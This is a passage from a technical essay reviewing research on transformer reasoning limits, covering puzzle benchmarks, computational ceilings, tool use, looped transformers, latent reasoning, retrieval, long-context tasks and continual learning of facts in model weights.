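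A later model gave different results on the two puzzles. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) let Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that it did not have to write one long answer. It still began to fail at around eight disks. On River Crossing, it solved the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had failed, and even puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The 100-pair puzzles are easier than they sound, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which allow far fewer solutions. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is to work out.

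For the Tower of Hanoi, the difficulty is mostly in carrying out the moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested transformers on the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks randomly relabelled so that memorised solutions would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve matched the one predicted if small random errors accumulate. This would explain why the algorithm didn't help, since a transformer can make such errors even when it has the right procedure.

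However, a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation. If models made one error every 40 moves, they would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it, so the error rate per move must rise as disks are added. The same model got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows that error correction can get a language model through more than a million steps without a mistake. Its software gave each move of a 20-disk puzzle to a separate call of the model, discarded suspicious answers and collected votes until one answer was ahead by a set margin. Without voting, a model would need to get 99.99993% of moves right to solve the puzzle without a mistake even half the time. The result should be credited to the model and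 its harness together, because the harness divided the task and passed the state from one call to the next.

### Does finite computation set a ceiling?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, make a more general argument against relying on language models for complex work. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for an input of a given length. For example, Llama 3.2 3B always performs 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations on an input of 17 tokens. The amount grows as N²·d, where N is the number of tokens and d is the length of the vector representing each token. Hartmanis and Stearns proved that some problems can't be solved in less than a certain amount of time. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model will necessarily "hallucinate" if a task needs more computation than N²·d, and that it can't reliably check another model's work on such a task either.

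The argument is sound for any fixed number of passes, but a model's total computation grows with the length of its answer. One of the paper's examples is to list every string of k tokens from a given set. The length of the list grows exponentially with k, but so does the number of passes the model makes while writing it, and each new string is easy to work out from the last. Another version of the task is to give only the number of strings, which is nᵏ for a set of n tokens and takes almost no computation.

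The example of matrix multiplication fails even for a single pass. The usual method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations. But writing the matrices down takes at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. (Faster methods than the usual one also exist, and the time a familiar method takes is not a proof that a problem needs that much.)

In the paper's main example, checking a solution is harder than finding one. The task is to confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest by comparing all of the roughly 10¹⁷ possible routes, which would be hard for any computer. Many other solutions are easy to check, including those of the Apple puzzles, where one only has to follow the moves.

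Sikka and Sikka give two reasons to doubt that reasoning models escape their limit. First, every step still has the same bounded computation, and a single step may need more than that. This is not an obstacle for problems in P, because Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the work can always be divided into steps small enough for one pass. Second, the token budget is much too small for many tasks. They are right about this. A 20-disk Tower of Hanoi would take about 10 million tokens at ten tokens per move. The ceiling therefore depends on budget and reliability, as it does for any physical computer, and a larger budget raises it.

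Tools raise the limit much further, since a short program can run for billions of steps. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) measured the effect on a synthetic task of adjustable depth. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 10 problems at depth 15, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 6. At depth 127, each solved 3 out of 100, and at depth 255 they solved 1 and 0. With tools, both solved all the shallow problems, and accuracy on deep ones was 88%, counting unfinished runs as failures. So even recent models that reason at length still fail on long calculations without tools, but they can use a program to do most of this work.

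An opinion piece in the Financial Express argues that tools only move the problem, because the model still has to recognise when it needs one. Transformers lack a built-in signal like Soar's impasse, and a model may give a confident wrong answer without calling a tool. But recognising that a calculation is long is usually far easier than doing it, so the computational limit on the calculation doesn't apply to the decision to call a tool. How often models make that decision correctly depends on their training.

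## Does running the same layers repeatedly help?

A chain of thought lets a transformer compute for longer, but each written token carries only about 17 bits back to the bottom layer. A looped transformer instead feeds the vectors that come out of a block of layers back into the same block, and picks the next token only after several rounds.

### One token, several passes

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) describes a common design with three parts. A few entry layers, called the prelude, process the tokens once. A block of middle layers then runs r times with the same weights. A few exit layers, called the coda, turn the result into scores for the next token. One of the paper's models has two entry layers, a block of four layers that runs four times, and two exit layers. Tokens pass through 2 + 4 × 4 + 2 = 20 layers, but the model stores weights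 for only eight.

Many designs also mix the output of the entry layers, e, back in before every pass. If zₜ stands for the vectors after t passes, then

zₜ₊₁ = R(W(zₜ, e)),

where W does the mixing and R is the repeated block. This step, called input injection, gives later passes direct access to the question even if earlier passes have overwritten part of it. It has mixed effects. When Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, added it to a model with 730 million parameters, the score on a test of short programs rose by 5.5 points, but the score on competition mathematics fell by 3.6.

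Looping lets information from higher layers reach lower ones, instead of moving only upward. In the second pass, the bottom layer of the block can use the top layer's first-pass result from a given position, both at that position and at later ones.

The simplest way to decide when to stop is to fix the number of passes in advance. Some models instead have an exit gate, a small network that determines after each pass whether to continue. Developers who want to vary the number of passes after training usually vary it during training too. For example, in some experiments in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) drew a random number of passes between two and eight for each batch.

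Training works backwards through all the passes to calculate how each weight should change. This takes a lot of memory, so some developers work back through only the last few passes, which is called truncated backpropagation.

Extra passes add no weights to store, but they also increase the computation needed to run the model. With ordinary looping, r passes through the whole stack take r times as long as one pass and r times as much memory for the keys and values of earlier tokens, because each pass produces its own.

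### From the Universal Transformer to Ouro

The Universal Transformer (Dehghani and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea of applying the same transformer layer repeatedly, with a number of passes that could vary with the input. For several years, most work on the idea was theoretical or used small models. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that repeats a middle block of layers, on 800 billion tokens. Ouro, which ByteDance released late that year, repeats its whole stack of layers. *Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ouro was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens and offers a simpler recipe that needs only 310 billion. *ARLoop* (2026) describes fully open looped models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on up to 500 billion tokens.

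Ouro's developers reported that their models, which have up to 2.6 billion parameters, match ordinary models several times their size. But running a model's layers four times also takes four times as much computation per token as running them once, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from looping itself.

Huang and colleagues compared four models of the same width, each trained on 336 billion tokens. One ordinary model had 28 layers and another had 112. The two looped models stored 28 layers but ran them as 112, either by repeating the whole stack four times, as Ouro does, or by repeating 12 middle layers eight times, as in Huginn. They therefore had as many weights as the small model and did as much computation as the large one. The table gives percentage scores, here without input injection:

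| | 28 layers | Whole stack looped | Middle looped | 112 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 29 | 55 | 62 | 64 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 13 | 21 | 33 | 48 |
| DROP (questions about a given text) | 31 | 36 | 39 | 41 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 40 | 46 | 47 | 55 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 25 | 29 | 29 | 39 |

Looping the middle layers closed 94% of the gap between the two ordinary models on school word problems, but only 25% on general knowledge. This makes sense, because extra passes add steps but no room to store more facts.

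The 112-layer model beat both looped models on all ten benchmarks in this comparison. Distinct layers were better for the same computation, so the argument for looping depended on its needing fewer weights. The gap was smaller when Huang and colleagues used mixtures of experts. Their looped mixture stored a quarter as many weights as a 112-layer mixture that used the same computation, yet it did better on GSM8K and DROP and equally well on MATH500.

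### A second chance to look up a fact

Looping might also help a model combine facts it has never combined before. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) trained small transformers to answer two-step questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?". The models first memorised the training questions and learned to answer new ones only after much longer training, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Even then, they succeeded only with facts that had been part of some two-step question during training, and failed completely when both facts had appeared only on their own.

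The likely reason is where the facts are stored. As with Biran's two-step questions, an ordinary transformer can use a fact as the second step only if a high enough layer holds a copy of it. If the fact is never used as a second step in training, training doesn't reward storing a copy there. A looped transformer runs its lower layers again, so it needs no second copy.

To test this, Kohli and colleagues invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts about them, then trained small networks on all the facts plus 273,600 two-step questions. They kept 5% of the facts out of these questions and used only those facts in the hardest test. A four-layer transformer failed this test when it ran its layers once, but learned to pass when it ran them twice. Learning took about 7,000 rounds through the training data when the layers ran twice, and about 2,000 when they ran four times.

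To check that the extra depth alone wasn't responsible, the researchers also trained an ordinary transformer with eight distinct layers. It did as much computation as the four-layer network with two passes, but its score stayed at zero however long it trained. The researchers read out the vectors in its layers and found that it often identified the intermediate answer correctly but then couldn't do the second lookup, while the looped network could do both.

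Looping might also help with the mismatch that Shi found in Qwen2.5, where training on a new fact taught the model to output "Japan" but not to produce the internal vector from which it looks up facts about Japan. In Kohli's networks, the output of one pass is the input to the next, and the same matrix represents entities as inputs and as predictions. A vector that means "Japan" at the end of the first pass may therefore work in the second pass as if the network had just read the word. No one has shown that this is why looping works here, and large looped models with separate entry and exit layers might not benefit in the same way.

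The repair is convincing for these networks, but they were trained very differently from language models. Every entity was a single token, every fact had the same simple form, and the network was trained on the data thousands of times. Large models train on most of their text once or a few times, and few of the facts they learn will be repeated thousands of times, so the delayed improvement may never happen.

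Kohli and colleagues also tested whether networks could follow longer chains of facts than those in their training data. Looped networks could if they were allowed more passes than usual, and varying the number of passes during training helped. But too many passes made correct predictions worse, which the researchers call overthinking, and this limited how long a chain the networks could follow.

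### Reasoning in vectors or in words

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", is a different way to reason without text (Hao and colleagues, 2024). It uses the model's final vector directly as the input for the next position, without turning it into a token. The reasoning still grows one position at a time, as a written chain does, whereas a looped transformer updates the vectors at all existing positions without adding new ones.

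Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compare these methods by representing a problem as a graph. Each node is a small calculation, with arrows to the nodes that need its result. A written chain of thought can work through the nodes one by one, so it needs a number of steps proportional to the size of the graph. Coconut and looped transformers can calculate all nodes at the same level together, so their number of steps is proportional to the graph's depth, which is the length of its longest path. Latent reasoning can therefore be much faster on a large but shallow graph, such as the one for combining cup shuffles in pairs.

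Let TCᵏ be the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with depth that grows as (log n)ᵏ. Latent reasoning with about (log n)ᵏ iterations can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ. A model that writes out the same number of steps can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. Most theorists believe that TCᵏ⁻¹ is smaller than TCᵏ, but nobody has proved it.

This speed can require a wider network. In a written chain, the network only has to be large enough to do the hardest single calculation. In Xu and Sato's general construction for latent reasoning, the network's size grows with the number of nodes because it processes many of them at once. Some problems don't require this growth. For the cups, Merrill and Sabharwal's looped transformer uses the same weights for lists of any length. But in a model of ordinary width, ten loops won't necessarily replace a thousand written steps.

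Written reasoning has its own formal advantage because a model that samples its tokens can carry out randomised methods, such as estimating how many solutions a problem has by drawing random candidates. Xu and Sato prove that some counts can be approximated this way, although no practical method is known for computing them exactly by deterministic latent reasoning. A looped language model can use both kinds of reasoning, since it still samples a token after its passes and can write out intermediate steps.

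Reasoning in writing and reasoning in vectors also differ in practice. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a blog post on looped models, points out that language models learn to reason in writing partly from texts in which people think problems through. No such texts exist for reasoning in vectors, so a model has to learn it from the results alone. People can also read and check a written chain of reasoning, although vectors may contain far more information.

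### What is a repetition worth?

Schwethelm and colleagues measured how much a repeated block contributes compared with new layers. They trained 116 models, all of them 20 layers deep in use, whose middle blocks ran once, twice, four or eight times. They then fitted a formula for the loss L, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

L = E + A · (N₁ + r^φ · N₂)^(−α) + B · D^(−β).

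N₁ is the number of weights the model uses once per token, N₂ is the number in the repeated block, and D is the number of training tokens. The researchers estimated the other constants from the data, and the important one is φ. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks. If φ were 0, running it more than once would not help.

The estimated exponent is 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. A block that runs four times is therefore worth 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 distinct blocks, though it takes as much computation as four. For example, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes predicted text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion.

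Schwethelm and colleagues summarise this as about half a distinct block per repetition. That matches the formula's average over four passes, but over eight the average is only a third of a block. The gain shrinks from about 0.38 of a block on the second pass to about 0.16 on the eighth.

The value of φ depends on the model's training method and architecture. Truncated backpropagation lowered it to 0.38, which suggests that this shortcut trains the loop poorly. Running several residual streams in parallel between passes raised it to 0.65, making four passes equivalent to about 2.5 blocks.

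The loss is also an average over ordinary text, where predicting many tokens depends more on knowledge or grammar than on long reasoning. Looping did better in a small experiment on mathematics, reported in The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory*. Frey and colleagues let each layer of a 12-layer model repeat up to three times, and the model scored 6.4% higher on mathematics than an ordinary 36-layer model that used the same amount of computation. Looping barely helped on questions about everyday knowledge, but adding a bank of learned memory slots made up for part of the deficit.

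In Huang's comparison, by contrast, the 112-layer model outperformed the looped models in mathematics too. Frey's models had only about 200 million parameters and were trained on 14 billion tokens, so I would not expect the advantage Frey found to hold at every size.

The best design also depends on whether parameters or computation is the tighter limit. Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, trained models at Meta with up to a billion parameters and up to 32 passes. Repeating the whole stack gave the best results for a given number of parameters, while repeating only the middle layers gave more benefit for a limited amount of computation. Looping also made better use of computation when a small model had been trained on 160 tokens of text per parameter, which is more than its size justifies. A version with two passes, trained on half as much text, predicted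 better with about the same computation.

### When more passes make things worse

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained *LoopCoder-v2*, a family of programming models with 7 billion parameters, on 18 trillion tokens, using the same method for each model but a different number of passes. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, the model with one pass solved 43.0% of the tasks, the model with two passes solved 64.4%, and the model with three solved only 27.6%.

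These models use a parallel loop, which is faster than an ordinary one. In an ordinary loop, a token's second pass can't start until its first has finished. In a parallel loop, the second pass starts from the token's embedding plus the first-pass result for the previous token. That result already exists, so all passes for the new token can run at the same time. However, each later pass then builds on a result for the previous token instead of the current one. Yang, Guo and colleagues found that this mismatch stayed about the same size from pass to pass while the benefit of another pass shrank, so from the third pass on, the harm outweighed the benefit.

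A parallel loop also gives the newest token no more sequential depth than a single pass through the block, because the token's passes all run at the same time. The loop does bring in more information from earlier positions.

The two-pass limit therefore seems specific to this design rather than general to looping. Ekbote and colleagues also found that the original parallel loop lost quality as they added passes. Rescaling the token's embedding and the earlier result separately before combining them fixed most of the problem. With ordinary loops, their models generally kept improving up to about 16 passes, though by less each time. Beyond that, some got worse or became unstable. Giving each pass its own small adjustment to the shared weights helped and added 1.1–4.3% more parameters, but a model with twice as many distinct layers still did better with similar training computation.

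A looped model can also become less accurate when it runs for more passes than it did in training. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Ouro for different numbers of passes. By eight passes, its score on GSM8K had fallen 20.47% below its peak.

In small networks trained on addition, failures from running the same layers repeatedly have been traced to normalisation, the step that rescales the vectors. If the network rescales only the input to each sublayer, every pass adds to the residual stream, and the vectors grow until later passes can't use them. If it rescales the stream itself, the vectors stay bounded but often settle on a wrong answer.

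To fix this, they trained the network to settle into a good state. If the vectors z differ by a small error δ from a state z* that the block leaves unchanged, the error after one more pass is approximately Jδ. The matrix J describes how the block's output responds to small changes in its input. If every eigenvalue of J has magnitude below 1, repeated passes shrink the error and the vectors return to z*. They added a penalty that pushes the largest eigenvalue down, and varied the number of passes during training. Ouro's drop after eight passes shrank to 8.26%, and its best score rose by 4.01%.

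Stability has a limit of its own, however. Once the vectors have settled, another pass changes nothing. This protects an answer that the model has already found, but a harder problem needs passes that continue to make progress.

### Learning when to stop

Most tokens don't need a second pass through the same layers. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model two passes in the style of Ouro and compared its predictions after each. The second pass made almost no difference for 52% of tokens and made the prediction worse for 22%.

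They then trained a small decider together with the model. After each pass, it estimates whether another is worthwhile. To teach it, the researchers ran an extra pass on tokens that had already stopped and checked whether the prediction improved. The table compares the resulting system, TaH2, with the same base model trained without loops and with a version that always uses every pass. Scores are averages over ten benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science and tool use:

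| | Average score | Computation per token |
|---|---|---|
| No loops | 37.7% | 1.00× |
| Always two passes | 39.4% | 1.99× |
| Up to two passes | 40.6% | 1.21× |
| Always four passes | 40.3% | 3.97× |
| Up to eight passes | 42.5% | 2.37× |

Choosing the number of passes gave better results than always using the maximum, and took much less computation. You et al. also let the models write longer chains of thought and compared them at equal total computation. Versions built like Huginn and Ouro were less accurate than the model without loops, so using that computation to write more tokens would have helped more than the extra passes. TaH2 beat the best score of the model without loops by about 3.4 points on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

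The decider works somewhat like an impasse in Soar, since it detects that the model needs more steps before it outputs a token. But it predicts only whether one more pass will improve that token, whereas an impasse starts a full search.

### Tiny networks for puzzles

Some researchers have taken looping much further in very small networks that solve only one kind of puzzle. Many of them use ARC, a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. One puzzle might require filling every enclosed area with yellow, and another might require moving shapes until they touch a wall. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second exactly. (The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive environments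 instead.)

In 2025, Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. It has only 27 million parameters, divided between a fast module and a slow one, and repeatedly revises its answer. Its developers reported about 40% on the public puzzles of the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark and attributed the result to a brain-like hierarchy. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured 32% on puzzles it keeps private.

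ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, and the model scored nearly as well. The outer loop, in which the model feeds its answer back and improves it, mattered much more, especially during training. The model had also trained on the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not on their solutions, and it kept most of its score when these were almost the only puzzles it trained on. Its success is therefore closer to learning each puzzle from its examples than to applying a general skill. Huang and colleagues later found that separate fast and slow states brought no reliable benefit in looped language models either.

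The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published at Samsung in October 2025, replaces the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's two modules with a single two-layer network of about 7 million parameters. She reported that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 87% on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 55% on the puzzles for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. The company Pathway claims about 30% on ARC-AGI-1 for BDH-CQ, which has 150 million parameters.

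Several of these figures come from the systems' own developers, and each system is specialized. A network trained on Sudoku can't hold a conversation or solve a word problem. Even so, the results show that a few layers, run many times, can perform well on a suitable problem.

Articles about these models often mention that leading language models score 0% on the same hard Sudoku puzzles. Those scores come from early 2025 models, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they don't show what models can do in late 2026. The models were also tested without tools. A short search program can solve any ordinary Sudoku, so a language model that can run code only has to write one.

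### Loops in large commercial models

The largest looped model that a developer has publicly described appears to be GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to kv.by's Russian-language report *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4*, Z.ai adapted GLM-5, an ordinary model with 750 billion parameters, to run a block of 28 layers twice. Z.ai found that looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary ones given the same computation, as Schwethelm and colleagues had found on a much smaller scale. Converting a finished model worked better. In a trial with a 30-billion-parameter model, conversion added about 10% to the training cost and clearly improved quality, with the largest gains in mathematics, scientific reasoning and long texts.

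Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4 is as capable as models with two to three trillion parameters, but there were no independent tests when kv.by reported this. The second pass adds computation to every token the model generates, so any improvement in quality may not be worth the extra computation.

OpenAI's position is less clear. Two days before the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. According to 华尔街见闻's Chinese article *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is at most about twice as deep as in GPT-4. Astral Codex Ten takes this to mean that Astra uses loops, but only a few. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) still referred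 to "architecture rumors" a few days after the release.

Under Pachocki's limit, a block could run two or three times, but it could not keep running until the model solves a hard problem. If Astra needs thousands of sequential steps, it still has to do most of them by writing tokens.

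## Can memory and retrieval make up for fixed weights?

Written steps and looped layers both give a model more computation, but neither changes its weights. Anything the model works out is lost when the text leaves its context, unless the surrounding system saves a copy elsewhere.

### Four places for a new fact

An experiment in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) uses the invented fact that zorvathine is a metal that melts when it cools below −10 °C. A deployed system could store this fact in four places.

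The simplest form of memory is the context. When someone types a sentence into the prompt, the layers compute keys and values for its tokens, and every later position can attend to them. This works immediately and needs no training. The model can build on the sentence freely until the conversation ends, but then loses it. The sentence also takes up memory and computation for as long as it stays in the context.

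An external store is a file or database outside the model. Software saves text there and copies it back into the context when it seems relevant to a question. The store can grow almost without limit, and people can correct one entry without changing the others. However, the model can use only the entries that the search returns, and one stored fact can help it understand the next only if both are retrieved into the context together.

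Some systems update a small internal state as they process text. Mamba updates a recurrent state, while In-place TTT (test-time training) makes a small change to its weights in response to the current input and discards that change before the next input. Reading this state takes the same amount of compute however long the text was, and each update builds on the previous one. But a state of fixed size can't hold everything, so older details are lost.

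Finally, a developer can train the model on sentences about zorvathine to put the fact into the weights. The fact then takes up no context and is available in every pass, and later training starts from a model that already has it. This option is the closest to human learning, but it's also the riskiest, because the same weights encode everything else the model has learned and changing them can damage that.

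### A fixed model with a read-write memory

A language model with fixed weights, a limited context and no randomness can respond to only a finite number of inputs. In theory, this makes it much weaker than an ordinary computer, whose memory can always be extended. Schuurmans (2023) removed this limit in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* by connecting Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory.

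The memory is a table of named entries. One of them, "op", contains the next prompt. On each cycle, the software takes this prompt, fills in any values it refers to and passes it to the model. The model answers with text that assigns new values to entries, including a new prompt for "op". A pattern matcher copies the values into the table, and the cycle repeats until "op" contains "halt". Schuurmans deliberately kept the matcher too simple to run arbitrary programs by itself.

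He used this loop to simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. If the machine is in state A and reads a 0, for example, it leaves the 0 in place, moves right and switches to state B. The model only has to produce the right text for each combination of state and symbol. That comes to 29 cases, because one state does the same thing whichever symbol it reads. Flan-U-PaLM got all 29 right with its weights unchanged, so the combined system can run any algorithm if its memory is unlimited. (In 2024, Schuurmans and colleagues obtained universality without the external memory.)

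This shows that a system can be universal, but it is little evidence that the model inside it is competent. Schuurmans wrote the program, so the model never had to decide what to store or when to look it up. The model's behaviour was also brittle. Some other models failed, and Schuurmans couldn't get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else", one of the most basic constructs in programming, so he rewrote them all without the "otherwise".

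### What retrieval supplies

In the usual form of retrieval, software cuts documents into passages and converts each passage into a vector. When a question arrives, the software converts it into a vector, finds the passages with the closest vectors and copies those passages into the model's context. The model then uses them to answer as it would use any other text.

A different form changes the model's predictions directly and adds nothing to the context. *Generalization through Memorization* (2019) introduced it, and Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested whether it helps with reasoning. They first ran a language model over a collection of texts and stored two things for every position: the model's vector there and the token that came next. When the model generates text, the software finds the 1,600 or 2,048 stored vectors that are closest to the current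 one. Their next tokens then vote, and closer vectors count for more. The final probability of each token is

p = λ · p(neighbours) + (1 − λ) · p(model),

where λ is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Storing a vector for every token takes a lot of space, and 2.2 gigabytes of text became a store of 44 gigabytes.

The store helped three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters predict text from a source similar to its own. It also tended to help a little with tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. On school word problems, however, a store of general text lowered Llama 2's score from 14.8% to 12.1% and Llama 3's from 45.7% to 44.3%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from different Wikipedia passages, all three models scored slightly lower, even though the store contained millions of tokens from Wikipedia. Geng and colleagues conclude that this kind of retrieval harms reasoning. Many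 of the losses are under one point, and a few reasoning scores went up, so it's safer to say that retrieval didn't help reasoning.

One of their examples shows why. The question asks for an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and appeared in *Twin Peaks*. The two facts are in separate paragraphs, and the search found only actors from *Stargate SG-1*. Each search retrieves passages that resemble the current text, so it can easily match one half of a question and miss the other.

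Geng and colleagues then made sure that the correct answer was always among the retrieved tokens. Llama 3's score on HotpotQA doubled, but only to about 50%. They take this as an upper limit on what the method can do for reasoning. But the mixing formula may be partly responsible. With λ, the weight given to retrieval, at 0.3, a wrong token can still end up more probable than the correct one even when every retrieved token is correct. This happens if the model alone gives the wrong token a probability more than 43 percentage points higher.

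Retrieval into the context doesn't have this problem, and it can support reasoning if the search finds the facts for every step. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested this with 500 facts about drugs and 19 two-step questions, such as how potent a drug is, given the two proteins it blocks. The model answered none of the questions without the facts, six with all 500 in its context, and 15 when software retrieved just the facts needed for each step. With only 19 questions the exact figures mean little, but the gap is large and suggests that having every relevant fact in the context isn't enough.

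### Reasoning over long contexts

Current models are good at finding a particular piece of information in a long text, but much less reliable when they have to combine many pieces. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), frontier models have largely saturated RULER, the standard test of long contexts, but not OOLONG-synth, where answering a question requires classifying a whole collection of items and adding up the results. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. With 128,000-token contexts, they did well on several of the easier tasks, but their accuracy fell sharply as the tasks became harder.

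Counting beforehand can help a model answer questions about totals. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) condensed a set of records into a fixed-size summary and gave the model only the summary. The model reasoned better from it than from the full records, even when the records would have fit in its context.

The position of information in the context affects some models but not others. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed a mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of 64,000 tokens of other text. When the problem was in the middle, MiMo-v2-Flash scored 88 percentage points lower and Kimi K2.5 six points lower, while DeepSeek-V3.2's score did not drop. Such large differences between transformers suggest that training and the details of attention matter more here than the basic design. But some newer models still have this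 weakness. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 made the least use of a relevant sentence when it was near the middle, in contexts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

Models also have trouble learning from much shorter texts. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 contexts, averaging about 10,400 tokens, that experts wrote to contain knowledge models could not already have, such as the laws of a fictional country or the syntax of a new programming language. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks when given the contexts, compared with fewer than 1% for a model tested without them. On average, the models solved only 11.8% of the hardest tasks, which required working out a law from experimental data or simulating an unfamiliar environment.

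GPT-5.1 is several generations old, so current models may do better on CL-bench. But Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each completed only about 22% of the tasks in *HANDBOOK.md* (June 2026), a related test of how well agents follow long rulebooks while carrying out a task. More reasoning seemed to help when a model had overlooked what a rule implied, but not when it had missed the rule altogether.

### Learning that lasts

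*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides human intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, one of which is storing new information in long-term memory. It scores models with tests based on those psychologists use for people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with gains in seven of the ten abilities. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, which includes applying a user's preferences without a reminder, remembering the gist of a story and repeating a sequence exactly after a delay. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also gives both models zero for every part of this ability.

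Those zeros are unsurprising for models whose weights don't change in use. The effect of updating the weights is harder to predict, because training a network on something new often destroys part of what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

O'Neill and colleagues measured this by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 20 invented facts, one after another. They then asked about the first 19. Some questions required only recall, but others required the model to apply a fact or combine it with other knowledge. For example, would a vessel made of zorvathine stay solid if it held liquid nitrogen? The result depended heavily on the training method:

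| How the model learned each fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| The same statement, repeated in two formats | 1% |
| Answers written by a copy of the model that had the fact in its prompt | 13% |
| The model's own answers, corrected by such a copy | 27–31% |
| 24 varied examples, including questions and consequences | 46% |

In a further experiment, how well the model remembered a fact depended on how it learned later ones. After learning ten more facts from varied examples, the model could still answer 44–48% of questions about the first fact, compared with 8–9% after learning ten more by repetition. How it had learned the first fact made little difference. The varied examples also changed the weights less, which may explain part of their advantage.

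The model seems to have retained some of the forgotten facts but lost the ability to retrieve them. In the repetition runs, it failed every question about some facts, but a plain statement of such a fact typically kept about 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training. About two thirds of the model's wrong answers about these facts included content from a fact it had learned later.

Even with the best method, learning 20 facts lowered the model's average score on a small set of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting tasks from 81% to 62%. With the invented facts back in the prompt, the same model correctly answered 77% of the questions that required it to apply a fact or combine it with others, compared with about 46% from its weights alone.

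A much smaller change can also have side effects. Shi gave Qwen2.5-7B small updates, such as a person's new citizenship, then tested it on the same kind of fact about other subjects. After ordinary training, the model still answered 42% of the questions it had previously got right correctly. Shi's training method, which also penalises changes to the model's internal vectors for a few other subjects, raised this to 66%. On unrelated facts, the model scored 83% after ordinary training and 92% with Shi's method.

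### Different methods forget in different ways

Storing lessons in a prompt might seem to avoid forgetting, since the weights stay the same. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found otherwise when it compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B. The comparison measures forgetting as follows. Suppose a model learns K tasks in order, and R(i, k) is its accuracy on task k after it has learned task i. The average change in earlier tasks is then

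1/(K − 1) · Σ [R(K, k) − R(k, k)],

where the sum runs over every task except the last. A negative value means that the model has forgotten something.

In one test, the model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the best versions, improved the finance score by almost 40%. GEPA lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage because it kept rewriting the same instructions. SDFT, which trains the weights but keeps the model close to its own earlier predictions, was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting level.

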